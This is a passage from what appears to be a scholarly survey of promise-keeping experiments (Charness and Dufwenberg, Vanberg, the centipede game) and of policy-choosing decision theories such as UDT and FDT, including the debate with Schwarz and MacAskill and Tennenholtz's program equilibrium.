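*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) reports the most influential laboratory experiment on promises, which involved no face-to-face communication. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara played the following game once, in anonymous pairs.

- Player A chooses Out or In. If A chooses Out, both players get $5.
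- If A chooses In, B chooses whether to roll a die. If B doesn't roll, A gets nothing and B gets $14.
- If B rolls, B gets $10. A gets $12 if the die shows 2 to 6, and nothing if it shows 1.

B's roll represents effort by an employee or partner. It costs B $4 and brings A an average of $10. Nobody tells A what B chose, so an A who gets nothing can't tell whether B refused to roll or rolled a 1. No contract could punish B's choice, and it couldn't affect B's reputation. If both players are selfish, B won't roll, so by backward induction A stays out.

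In one version, B could first send A a written message saying anything that didn't reveal B's identity. In another, A could write to B. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran the game with a payoff of $7 each if A stayed out, which made trusting B less attractive. Between 42 and 49 pairs played each version.

| Payoff from staying out | Messages | A chose In | B chose to roll | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
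| $5 | None | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | B to A | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 | A to B | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | None | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | B to A | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages from B had large effects, although they couldn't change the game's payoffs. Without messages, A's average return from trusting B in the $5 game was $4.40, less than the $5 for staying out. With messages, it rose to $6.70.

Charness and Dufwenberg sorted the messages into promises and empty talk. A statement that B would roll counted as a promise, while "Please choose In so we can get paid more" counted as empty talk. Across the two versions with messages from B, 79% of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who sent no promise. A chose In after 79% of promises and 37% of the time otherwise.

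Player B therefore profited from making a promise but not from keeping it. In the $5 game, 92% of A players chose In after a promise and 50% without one. A player B who promised and rolled could expect about $9.60, one who promised and didn't roll $13.25, and one who made no promise and didn't roll $9.50. In the $7 game, the corresponding figures are about $9, $11.70 and $9. Having a conscience earned B hardly anything in this setting, because A couldn't tell from a written message whether B had one.

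Charness and Dufwenberg explain the kept promises by *guilt aversion*, a dislike of letting people down. On this theory B's guilt depends on how much B thinks A expects to get. Let τ be B's estimate of the probability that A gives to a roll. A then expects $10τ, and gets nothing if B doesn't roll. If γ measures how sensitive B is to guilt, B rolls when

$$14 - 10\gamma\tau < 10$$

or when γτ is above 0.4. A promise can raise τ, and so give B a reason to roll that B didn't have before. Hodgson's utilitarians had no way to start this process, but A has some reason to believe B, since some people feel guilty about disappointing others.

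The players' guesses fit the theory. After everyone had chosen, A players guessed what share of B players had rolled, and B players guessed what the A players had guessed. A guess close to the truth earned $5. When B could send messages in the $5 game, B players who rolled thought, on average, that the A players had guessed 73%, while those who didn't roll thought they had guessed 45%. In every version, B players rolled more often if they thought A expected it.

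Other familiar motives don't explain these results well. A concern for fair shares can't explain the effect of a message, because B knows the shares with or without one. A wish to repay kindness would make B less likely to roll after a promise, because an A who believes the promise expects to gain from choosing In and so looks less generous. But B players who intended to roll for some other reason may have assumed that others would expect it of them, in which case the decision to roll led to their guesses rather than the other way round.

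### Keeping one's word or meeting expectations

A promise also raises the other person's expectations, so it is hard to tell whether people keep promises because they made them or because of those expectations. Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) separated the two motives with 192 students in Jena. Pairs exchanged messages before either partner knew who would decide. The computer then picked one of each pair to choose between rolling and not rolling, with the same payoffs as before, in euros. In half of the pairs, it also replaced the other partner with someone from a different pair. The deciding player knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation, but the new partner didn't know about it.

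A newcomer who had received a promise from somebody else therefore expected as much as an original partner would. Those who had promised rolled 73% of the time for their original partner but 54% of the time for a newcomer relying on someone else's promise. If they had only wanted to avoid disappointing others, they should have treated the two alike. Newcomers who had received no promise did about as well as those who had, at 52%. Deciding players knew that newcomers with a promise expected more than those without one, but they didn't act on it.

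Vanberg's data give little sign that talking to a partner creates loyalty without a promise, because people who hadn't promised rolled 52% of the time for their original partner, no more than for a newcomer. His players do seem to have treated a promise as owed to the particular person who received it. They had usually exchanged promises, though, so breaking one also meant going back on a mutual agreement, which may feel worse than breaking the one-sided promise in the Santa Barbara game.

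Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, kept each pair together and varied the recipient's expectations. Their 280 students in Los Angeles played a game in which the deciding player might be unable to perform. After she had sent her message and the recipient had agreed to play, both learned whether a reliable or an unreliable device would determine if she could. The reliable device made performance possible five times in six, and the unreliable one once in six. A recipient who believed she would perform whenever she could would therefore expect $10 with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. The deciding player said what she would do in each case if she turned out to be able to perform. Her promise and her options were the same in both cases.

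People who had promised gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a statistically significant difference. People who hadn't promised gave only slightly more with the reliable device, and the difference was not significant. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that people care about expectations that their own promises support, but much less, if at all, about other expectations. This fits Vanberg's finding, because his newcomers' expectations came from somebody else's promise. However, a change of up to $8 in what the recipient could expect moved promisers' average payment by only 60 cents. Each player also answered for both devices, which may have encouraged some to think their answers should differ.

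*Promises, Expectations & Causation* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2018) varied both what recipients expected and whether the deciding player had made the promise. In Vanberg's game, 192 students in Rome were told that the chance of a partner switch was either 25% or 75%. Recipients of a promise expected more when a switch was unlikely, and the deciding players knew this. But those who had made a promise and kept their original partner rolled 51% of the time when expectations were high and 58% when they were low. If anything, this is the opposite of what guilt aversion predicts, a theory Dufwenberg had helped to propose. Players clearly preferred to keep their own word only when a switch was likely. They then rolled 58% of the time for their original partner and 28% for a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. When a switch was unlikely, the rates were 51%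 and 47%.

The results from Los Angeles and Rome may conflict less than they seem to. In Rome the deciding players' estimates of what recipients expected differed by only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a much larger change in Los Angeles shifted behaviour by only a few percentage points, the change in Rome could easily have had an effect too small to detect in 286 decisions. Guilt about disappointing people probably plays some part in promise-keeping, but a minor one in games like these.

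It is less certain that the promises themselves make people more trustworthy. In all these experiments the players decided whether to promise, and trustworthy people may be more willing to. Ismayilov and Potters tested this in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* Even when nobody delivered the message, people who wrote a promise were more trustworthy than those who didn't. This suggests that people like to be consistent with what they have said. But when the experimenters allowed only messages that contained no promise, average cooperation didn't fall. Promises may partly reveal who was going to cooperate anyway, while the chance to communicate makes people more cooperative.

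*Promises on the go* reports two field studies with 406 German students at a university cafeteria, a less artificial setting than a laboratory. In the first, 63% kept a promise to pay back at least half of a €4 endowment, although they had no foreseeable reason not to keep all the money. In a control group that simply decided whether to return money, 22% did so. In the second, 54% kept a promise to stamp and post a postcard. In another study, a trust game with more than 700 people, communicating beforehand raised cooperation by about half, and the gain was just as large when the trusted person decided three weeks later.

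Hume's penalty of never being trusted again can't explain these results, since the people were anonymous or had nothing more to gain from each other. The results fit his moral sentiment better. But many people in every study broke their word, including 42% of the group in Rome that kept its promises most often.

### The centipede game

The centipede game is about trust without any promise. Rosenthal introduced it in the 1981 paper that also discussed the chain store. Two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger of two piles of money, which ends the game, or to pass, which makes the piles grow. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published the first experiments in 1992. In their shorter version, the piles began at $0.40 and $0.10 and doubled with each pass.

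| Game ends when | First player gets | Second player gets | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 | 7% |
| Second player takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 | 36% |
| First player takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 | 37% |
| Second player takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 | 15% |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 | 5% |

At move 4, the last move, the second player does better by taking than by passing, so the first player should take at move 3, and so on back to move 1. If the players follow this reasoning, called backward induction, the first player takes immediately and they get $0.50 between them, when they could have had $8 by always passing. Only 7% of the games ended at the first move. In a six-move version, about 1% did.

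Most of these players weren't giving anything up. At move 2, about 60% of second players passed, so a first player who passed once and then took the money at move 3 would average a little over $1, compared with $0.40 for taking it at once. Given how others behaved, a selfish player did best to pass at every move except the last. About a quarter of the players who reached move 4 passed, giving up $1.60 to benefit the other player. Their generosity made it profitable for selfish players to pass earlier. McKelvey and Palfrey explained the results with a model in which about one player in twenty is an altruist, others imitate the altruists for a while, and everyone makes mistakes. Kreps and his colleagues had proposed the same mechanism for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

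Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested whether better reasoners would behave differently. In 2009 they reported that 69% of the games between chess players at tournaments ended at the first move, and that every grandmaster who moved first took the money at once. In the laboratory, students almost never stopped at the first move against other students, but about 30% did when they knew they were facing chess players. The students' ability to reason was the same in both cases, but they expected chess players to act differently from other students.

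In 2011 Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff reported nearly the opposite result. Only about 4% of chess players at American tournaments stopped at the first move of the centipede game, and none of the grandmasters did. The players also took part in a game in which two people take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who works backward from 100 finds the totals to aim for, which are 89, 78, 67 and so on down to 1. The game tests backward induction but not trust, because one player's loss is the other's gain. Many of the chess players solved it, but those who did were no more likely to stop early in the centipede game.

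Chess players can therefore do the induction and still decide not to follow it. The two groups of grandmasters probably differed in what they expected of each other, or in how they viewed taking money from a colleague. Stopping at once is the best choice against someone who will stop at the next move but a poor one against someone likely to pass, so the results don't show that either group reasoned better.

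### Conduct as evidence about rationality

Similar caution applies to promises, because the experimenters set the payments but not the players' utilities. The students who rolled may all have cared more about keeping a promise than about the $4 at stake, so their conduct doesn't refute standard theory. A real test would need someone who keeps a promise despite judging that breaking it would be better, all things considered. We can never observe such a person if we infer preferences from choices alone. If preferences are comparative judgements, as Verbeek and Andreou hold, we would have to measure the judgement separately, and these experiments measured only people's choices and expectations.

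The fact that some players broke their promises doesn't show that doing so was rational. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan 1993) reports evidence that economists behave more selfishly than other people. Economists may have learned what is rational, or only what their teachers call rational, and some may have been more selfish before they studied economics.

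Experiments are more useful for judging decision procedures, because the benefits of a procedure depend partly on how other people respond to it. Gauthier's and Frank's arguments both require that people can recognise a trustworthy partner. The evidence is that they can do so a little, mainly when they talk about the choice in question. The laboratory games with written messages removed most of the cues Frank had in mind, and in the Santa Barbara game honest players earned no more than those who openly promised nothing. A hitchhiker with a conscience would have a better chance of benefiting from it than those players did, because the driver can see his face and the ride is worth a thousand times the fare.

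## Decision theories that choose policies, 2009–2026

A conscience can get the hitchhiker home by changing what he wants. Since 2009 several writers, most of them outside academic philosophy, have tried to get the same result by changing his decision rule instead. Their hitchhiker is as selfish as Parfit's and would rather keep the $1,000, but under his rule it is rational to pay once he is in town. He can therefore say honestly at the roadside that he will pay, without needing a contract, a hypnotist or guilt to make him do it.

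### Choosing an output instead of an act

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in 2009, in a post on the forum LessWrong called "Towards a New Decision Theory". In standard theory, an agent makes an observation, revises its probabilities and then picks the best act. Dai's agent keeps its original probabilities and picks the response to the observation that would have looked best beforehand, across all the worlds it then thought possible, including those the observation has since ruled out. In 2010 Dai changed the theory so that the agent picks a whole *policy*, a response to every observation it might make, at once. The agent ranks policies by the expected utility each had before any observations, much as Meacham's cohesive decision theory ranks strategies, and it doesn't reconsider the policy when it learns which situation it is in.

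Yudkowsky and Soares call their version *functional decision theory* (FDT). They treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes in beliefs, aims and observations. The agent should ask which output of this very function would lead to the best outcome:

$$FDT(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(FDT(P,G,x)=a)\big)$$

P stands for the agent's beliefs, G for a graph of what depends on what, x for the observations and V for the value of the outcome. The *do* operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means setting a variable to some value, working out the effects on everything that depends on it, and leaving the rest alone. In the same notation, CDT is

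$$CDT(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(Act=a),\,Obs=x\big)$$

An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) considers changing a single physical act while holding its observations fixed. With functional decision theory (FDT), the agent instead considers changing what its decision function returns for those observations, wherever anyone runs or predicts the function. It doesn't hold the observations fixed, because it might never have made them if the function returned something else.

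Yudkowsky and Soares explain the kind of dependence they mean with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both are adding 6,288 and 1,048 and show 7,336. Neither affects the other, but anyone who imagines one correctly showing a different sum has to imagine the other showing it too. If both happen to be pink, though, a person can imagine one in a different color without changing the other. A good prediction of someone's choice is like the second calculator's answer, because the predictor has worked through the same reasoning.

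In the simplest example, a woman plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a psychological twin who reasons exactly as she does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000. She defects under causal decision theory (CDT) because her choice can't affect her twin's. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she asks what their shared reasoning should conclude, and cooperates.

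EDT also favours cooperating here, but FDT differs from it when a correlation doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. Suppose smoking is harmless, and a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Under a simple form of EDT, people should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. Under FDT, those who enjoy smoking should smoke, because whether they have the lesion doesn't depend on how they decide.

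### What the hitchhiker should do

Let a be the probability that the driver judges the traveller correctly, whether or not the traveller will pay. A traveller whose decision function returns "pay" gets a lift with probability a, and then ends up with 999,000. If it returns "keep the money", he gets a lift only if the driver misjudges him, which has probability 1 − a, and then ends up with 1,000,000.

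$$EU(\text{pay}) = 999{,}000\,a$$

$$EU(\text{keep the money}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-a)$$

Paying has the higher expected value when the driver's accuracy, a, is above 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025. At 99% accuracy, the expected value is 989,010 for paying and 10,000 for not paying. Topper uses a driver who is right only 70% of the time, and paying is still better, at 699,300 against 300,000.

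Under FDT, the traveller does this calculation at the cash machine, after he has been rescued. It would be unremarkable if he did it at the roadside. When he considers keeping the money, he imagines a world in which travellers who reason as he does keep it, and so the driver has probably left him in the desert. He doesn't hold fixed the fact that he is in town, even though he can see that he is.

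Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this involves any belief in backward causation. They regard imagined alternatives as tools for choosing, like notes on scratch paper, and point out that CDT's alternatives are peculiar too. A follower of CDT who faces a nearly perfect predictor imagines that the prediction would stay the same if he chose differently, so he always imagines that the predictor fails this one time.

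In this calculation, the promise itself gives the traveller no reason to pay. If the driver picks up everyone she meets, her decision doesn't depend on what he will do, and FDT recommends keeping the money. The same goes for a promise to someone who can't tell honest people from dishonest ones. FDT recommends keeping a promise when the other person acted on a reasonably good prediction that one would. It therefore supports keeping promises in many more cases than standard theory does, but a selfish follower of FDT would still cheat people who trusted him without checking whether he was honest.

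The theory also applies to private resolutions. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a woman would gain a great deal from getting fit but hates every visit to the gym. Under CDT she skips today's visit, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient to make her go next week. Under FDT she notices that next week's decision will be like today's, so she will reach the same conclusion both times. This works only if nothing relevant changes in the meantime. For example, someone who enjoys television more after watching one episode faces a different decision about whether to watch the next.

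### Two separate ideas

FDT differs from CDT in two ways. It chooses as if the observations had not yet been made, and it has a different account of what depends on the choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates these differences. It uses diagrams in which every variable has an extra node for whatever governs it. A decision's extra node is the agent's decision rule, meaning what the agent would do on each possible observation. A theory is *updateless* if it chooses the rule and ignores what the agent has observed, and *updateful* if it chooses the act and takes the observations as given. Either kind can be evidential, causal or functional.

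Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is the test case for being updateless. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker is in the same situation, where someone has provided a benefit worth $1 million because she expected the agent to give up $1,000 afterwards. Many people want to pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to how the stories are told and to the moral overtones of cheating a rescuer.

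MacDermott and colleagues work out what all six theories recommend.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

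In the middle column, the three updateless theories recommend taking one box and the others recommend taking both. Views about copies and logical dependence make no difference there or in the hitchhiker's case, which has the same structure. The hitchhiker gets home if he follows an updateless form of CDT, because his way of choosing shows in his face and so physically affects what the driver believes. Only the twin case requires the more disputed idea that one can treat another agent's choice as depending on one's own reasoning.

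With a 99% accurate predictor, followers of ordinary CDT or EDT can expect about $11,000 from the transparent boxes, and updateless agents $990,010. (The last $10 comes from the 1% chance that the second box is wrongly empty and they take the $1,000.) MacDermott and colleagues add that an agent needs both changes to get this result. If it chose a whole rule but still took the full boxes as given, it would choose a rule that takes both boxes.

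The diagrams also help answer the complaint that such stories are incoherent. If the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, an agent can make every forecast wrong by resolving to take one box only when the million is missing. This can't happen if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, because the agent's rule determines that choice even if the agent never sees one.

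The hitchhiker has already been rescued when he pays, but in *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009, the person who pays has received nothing. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, provided she predicts that you would have paid on tails. Suppose it lands tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so paying is the right choice under UDT. But you now know that you won't get the $10,000, and you will never play again.

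UDT and Gauthier's later theory disagree about this case. By Gauthier's test, the hitchhiker should pay, but the person being mugged should refuse when the coin lands tails, because she is then $100 worse off than if she had never been someone who pays. UDT resembles the view Gauthier gave up, on which an agent should follow the original plan however things turn out.

UDT therefore supports some threats that Gauthier's test rules out. If the enemy in Kavka's deterrence case can read the defender's policy, a policy of retaliating looks better beforehand. An updateless leader would then retaliate after an attack, even though that could only add to the harm. Someone who likes what UDT recommends to the hitchhiker has to consider whether they also accept this retaliation.

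### The argument from utility

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for taking only one box when both are transparent. First, followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves in advance to take one box, and if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to act predictably as though one had. Second, followers of EDT would pay for a blindfold, since seeing the million leads them to take both boxes and so to lose it, and a rational agent shouldn't have to pay to avoid information. Third, agents who take one box nearly always find a million in front of them. They say this last point gives the others their force. They think everyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be odd to have to hide the correct theory of rationality from her for her own good.

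This argument extends the old taunt that two-boxers end up poor to cases in which EDT also does badly. The usual reply is that a predictor can reward any kind of foolish choice. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a predictor could pay people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and that this wouldn't make it a good way to choose. They set such problems aside as unfair. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what it does in that problem, not on how it reached its decision. They know of no fair problem in which a rival theory does better than FDT.

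They admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but the FDT agent can never escape it, while followers of other theories sometimes can.

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, disputes the claim that FDT does better. Schwarz, a decision theorist, published his objections after refereeing the FDT paper for a journal, which rejected it. In his central example, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out. A blackmailer who predicts people extremely well, though not infallibly, demands a single payment of $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can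 no longer avoid it.

A similar example in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper shows that how well the theories do in such cases depends on how one takes the average. A blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging information, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000. She starts the program only if she expects payment. Suppose that 0.09% of the time she expects payment from someone who won't pay.

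| | Someone who pays | Someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of blackmail | 100% | 0.09% |
| Average loss over everyone | $1,000 | $900 |
| Loss once blackmailed | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

FDT uses the middle row, so it recommends refusing, even after people receive the letter. FDT would recommend paying if the blackmailer made this mistake more than 0.1% of the time. CDT uses the bottom row. Both rows are correct, but they describe different groups of people.

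A commenter on Schwarz's page, artifax, replied that nobody ends up in the situations where refusing goes badly if the predictor is perfect, and that such situations are rare if the predictor is good. Schwarz accepted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he prefers to compare the theories' results over a wide range of decision problems, however the problems came about, and he thinks followers of CDT generally do better on that test. He added that he couldn't prove his test was the better one.

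In another of his examples, a man is wondering whether to have a child, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So FDT recommends having the child. Among people who are alive and face this choice, those who follow CDT have much better lives. FDT looks better only if the population being compared includes people who might never have been born, and it isn't obvious that a man deciding how to live should care about that comparison.

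Schwarz also doubts that a fair test can settle which decision theory is right. A defender of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on what is already in the box as well as on the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares call it fair because they think the contents depend on the choice in the relevant sense. Each side's notion of a fair test includes its own view of what depends on what, so doing well on such a test can't show that the view is right.

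### Bomb

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, took the objection further in "A Critique of Functional Decision Theory", posted on LessWrong in 2019. In his example, you have to take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs you $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box. If she had expected you to take the other one, she would have put no bomb there. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so no one else can learn from your choice.

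Under FDT, the rational choice is to take the left-hand box even though it contains the bomb. An agent whose function returns "left" in this situation nearly always finds that box empty and saves $100. It finds a bomb only when the predictor makes a mistake, which has a chance of one in 10²⁴. An agent whose function returns "right" always pays the $100. Returning "left" therefore has the higher expected value unless avoiding death by burning is worth more than 10²⁶ dollars.

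MacAskill thinks FDT's advice about the bomb violates a principle that any decision theory should respect: someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the one that brings more. The hitchhiker in town also knows what each option will bring, so by the same principle he should keep the money. People who think he should pay therefore can't use that principle to reject FDT's advice about the bomb.

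They could say that the two cases differ in how the bet turned out. The hitchhiker gives up $1,000 and keeps most of what his way of deciding gained him, while the person facing the bomb gives up everything for a saving that only other people, or other possible versions of herself, enjoy. Gauthier's test separates the cases this way. An updateless theory can't, because it weights every outcome by its probability beforehand and gives no extra weight to the one that happened. Its defenders accept this, but point out that anyone ranking agents in advance would expect those who go left to do better, and that the story describes the one case in a trillion trillion where they don't.

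The story's extreme numbers also make it a poor test of intuition. Someone who saw the bomb would have much better reason to doubt what she had heard about the predictor than to believe she was witnessing a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. But the same dispute arises with less extreme numbers, as the blackmail example shows.

### What depends on a decision function

MacAskill and Schwarz also ask whether FDT gives definite advice. To compare options, an agent has to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't return. Schwarz notes that when mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. On that understanding, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the second box would be empty and would also contain a million. It is also unclear whether the function would still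 return the same thing for other problems if it returned something different for this one. If it wouldn't, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

MacAskill questions what counts as running the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that behaves like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. Whether it computes the same function depends on what the minus sign means to its users, which doesn't seem like something that should determine whether someone takes one box. He also objects that FDT's advice can reverse when a predictor switches from relying on a mere correlation to reasoning, however crudely, about the agent, even if the predictor's accuracy stays the same.

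Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a method for finding these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, but argue that people reason well enough about unproved mathematical claims, even though either the claim or its negation must be impossible, and that an agent needs to answer only a narrow range of such questions. MacDermott and colleagues are more concerned, because people can discover causes by experiment, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn what depends on its own function. They suggest updateless EDT as an adequate substitute, since it needs only ordinary correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in problems that may not be well defined.

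The difficulty is serious for the twin case and for predictors of unknown design. It hardly affects the hitchhiker, because he only needs to know how often drivers recognize people who will pay.

### Populations and policies

Topper hoped to settle the question of performance with a computer simulation. It starts with 10,000 agents playing one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas in random pairs. Two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player gets 1. A third of the agents always defect, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. Each player receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. The FDT agents work out that they should cooperate when the signal indicates that the other player also follows FDT, and otherwise defect.

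In the first generation the FDT agents average 6.8, the defectors 6.1 and the cooperators 3.1. Successful agents then reproduce more often, and FDT takes over. If the signal is right 60% of the time or less, the FDT agents never find it worthwhile to cooperate, so they do no better than the defectors. If it is right about 65% of the time or more, they eventually win. They also win when 90% of the starting population are defectors, but only because random mutation adds to their numbers, and without it the proportions hardly change.

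In another simulation, agents faced transparent boxes one at a time. With a 99% accurate predictor, the FDT agents quickly became dominant. They also dominated three of six runs with random payoffs and accuracies, and the predictor was at least 68.9% accurate in all three.

Topper's defectors stand for followers of CDT, which is fair for selfish people who play only once. But the winning agents succeed by cooperating with those who look like their own kind, and a population of Gauthier's constrained maximizers or of people with Frank's conscience could do the same. No agent in the simulation can evolve to look like a follower of FDT while defecting. The simulation also assumes that two FDT agents with the same signal always choose alike, which builds in the link between their choices that FDT relies on and CDT ignores. The results show that this way of choosing can spread where others can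 partly detect it, which Gauthier and Frank had already argued and Schwarz doesn't deny.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers keep ranking theories without saying what they mean by doing well. He compares theories by the average utility a population would have if a policy-maker got everyone to follow the same theory, perhaps through education. CDT does at least as well as EDT by this measure if people's beliefs are correct and the theory they follow affects their welfare only through their acts.

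In Newcomb's problem the second condition can fail, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability that she predicts two-boxing. The switch gains each person $1,000 from the first box and loses them an expected $1,000,000Δ from the second, so CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001. If she bases her prediction on age, sex and education, which a change of theory wouldn't alter, Δ is 0 and people should learn CDT. If she reads their faces or brains, Δ is probably far above 0.001 and they should learn EDT.

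Sjölander doesn't test FDT, though any theory on which everyone takes one box would score the same as EDT under his assumptions. An FDT agent that knew how the predictor worked would presumably take one box if the predictor responded to the agent's way of deciding and both if she didn't, doing well either way. His result is useful because it makes part of the dispute a factual question about what the predictor detects. But his policy-maker acts before the prediction, so his question about what she should teach is the procedure question. Someone who thinks that the rational act may differ from the most useful teaching has no reason to accept his measure as a test of rationality.

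### Christiano's integrity rule

People can't work out how everyone they know models their decision-making. In "Integrity for Consequentialists" (2016), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a rule they can follow. When weighing an option's consequences, they should assume that choosing it would make everyone know they are the sort of person who chooses it.

The traveller at the cash machine then has to imagine that the driver knows whether he is the sort who pays. If this means she already knew at the roadside, she wouldn't have rescued someone who would keep the money, so he pays. The rule is stricter than FDT about secret breaches, because FDT gives weight to other people's predictions only as far as they are accurate. If the son who made a promise to his dying father is sure that his father couldn't tell whether he meant it, FDT gives him no reason to keep his word, but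 Christiano's rule still requires him to imagine his father knowing. Someone who doubts that other people are so perceptive could still adopt the rule as a safeguard, since people who think they can get away with a breach are often wrong.

The rule doesn't make promises absolute. If you break a lunch appointment to drive an injured stranger to hospital, and everyone learns that you are the sort of person who would, hardly anyone will trust you less. An agent following the rule considers the harm of being known for breaking this kind of promise for this kind of reason, and sometimes that harm is small. Rawls's practice of promising similarly allows excuses, but here the agent weighs them by their consequences.

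The rule can also recommend revenge that does no good at the time, because a reputation for retaliating can deter people from doing harm. Christiano later became more hesitant about retaliation. The rule itself doesn't distinguish a reputation for keeping promises from one for carrying out threats, so anyone who wants only the first needs a separate reason to reject the second, such as the damage that retaliation does when people misjudge who deserves it.

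### Different questions

Schwarz proposes keeping CDT and changing what agents care about. If the twin minds her sister's prison sentence as much as her own, CDT tells her to stay silent, and a man proud enough to prefer ruin to submission won't attract blackmailers. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises. He concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT, but this doesn't persuade him that FDT's recommendations are right.

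Someone can therefore accept CDT as the standard for acts and still decline to build a selfish agent that follows it. CDT supports this, because a builder who works before the driver looks at the traveller can cause a rescue by building a traveller who will pay. MacAskill suggested evaluating acts, dispositions and decision procedures separately, each by its own consequences. He also suggested that the important question for someone designing an artificial agent is which procedure to build in. On this view, as on Parfit's, the traveller has an excellent way of deciding but acts irrationally when he pays.

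Schmied offers a similar reading, on which FDT is better understood as a "commitment theory" than as a decision theory, though he doesn't ultimately endorse it. FDT would then specify which commitments it would be good for agents to have made, and CDT could still specify what to do when they haven't made them, so the two theories would no longer compete.

Followers of FDT have reason to resist this division of labour. They hold that a traveller who is already in town and never bound himself to anything should pay. If FDT only described good commitments, it would not apply to him. Followers of CDT can resist too, since CDT can already be used to judge which commitments are worth making when there is a chance to make them. The traveller has had no such chance, and he should still pay according to FDT but not according to CDT.

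## Agents that can read each other, and the danger of committing too early, 2004–2026

The driver has only the hitchhiker's face to judge by. If the hitchhiker were a computer program whose code she could read, she would know what it would do in town, and nothing on the way could change that. Promises are easy to believe when others can inspect the commitments behind them. But such commitments also create a new problem, because an agent that can bind itself to a reasonable bargain can just as easily bind itself to a greedy one.

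### Programs that cooperate with their copies

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Defecting dominates. Now suppose that the players submit computer programs instead of choosing acts. Each program receives the text of the other one and then cooperates or defects. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, built on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers decide whether to open their private disk space to public use, and each can submit this program:

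*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ, so the remaining copy defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in earlier work by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998).

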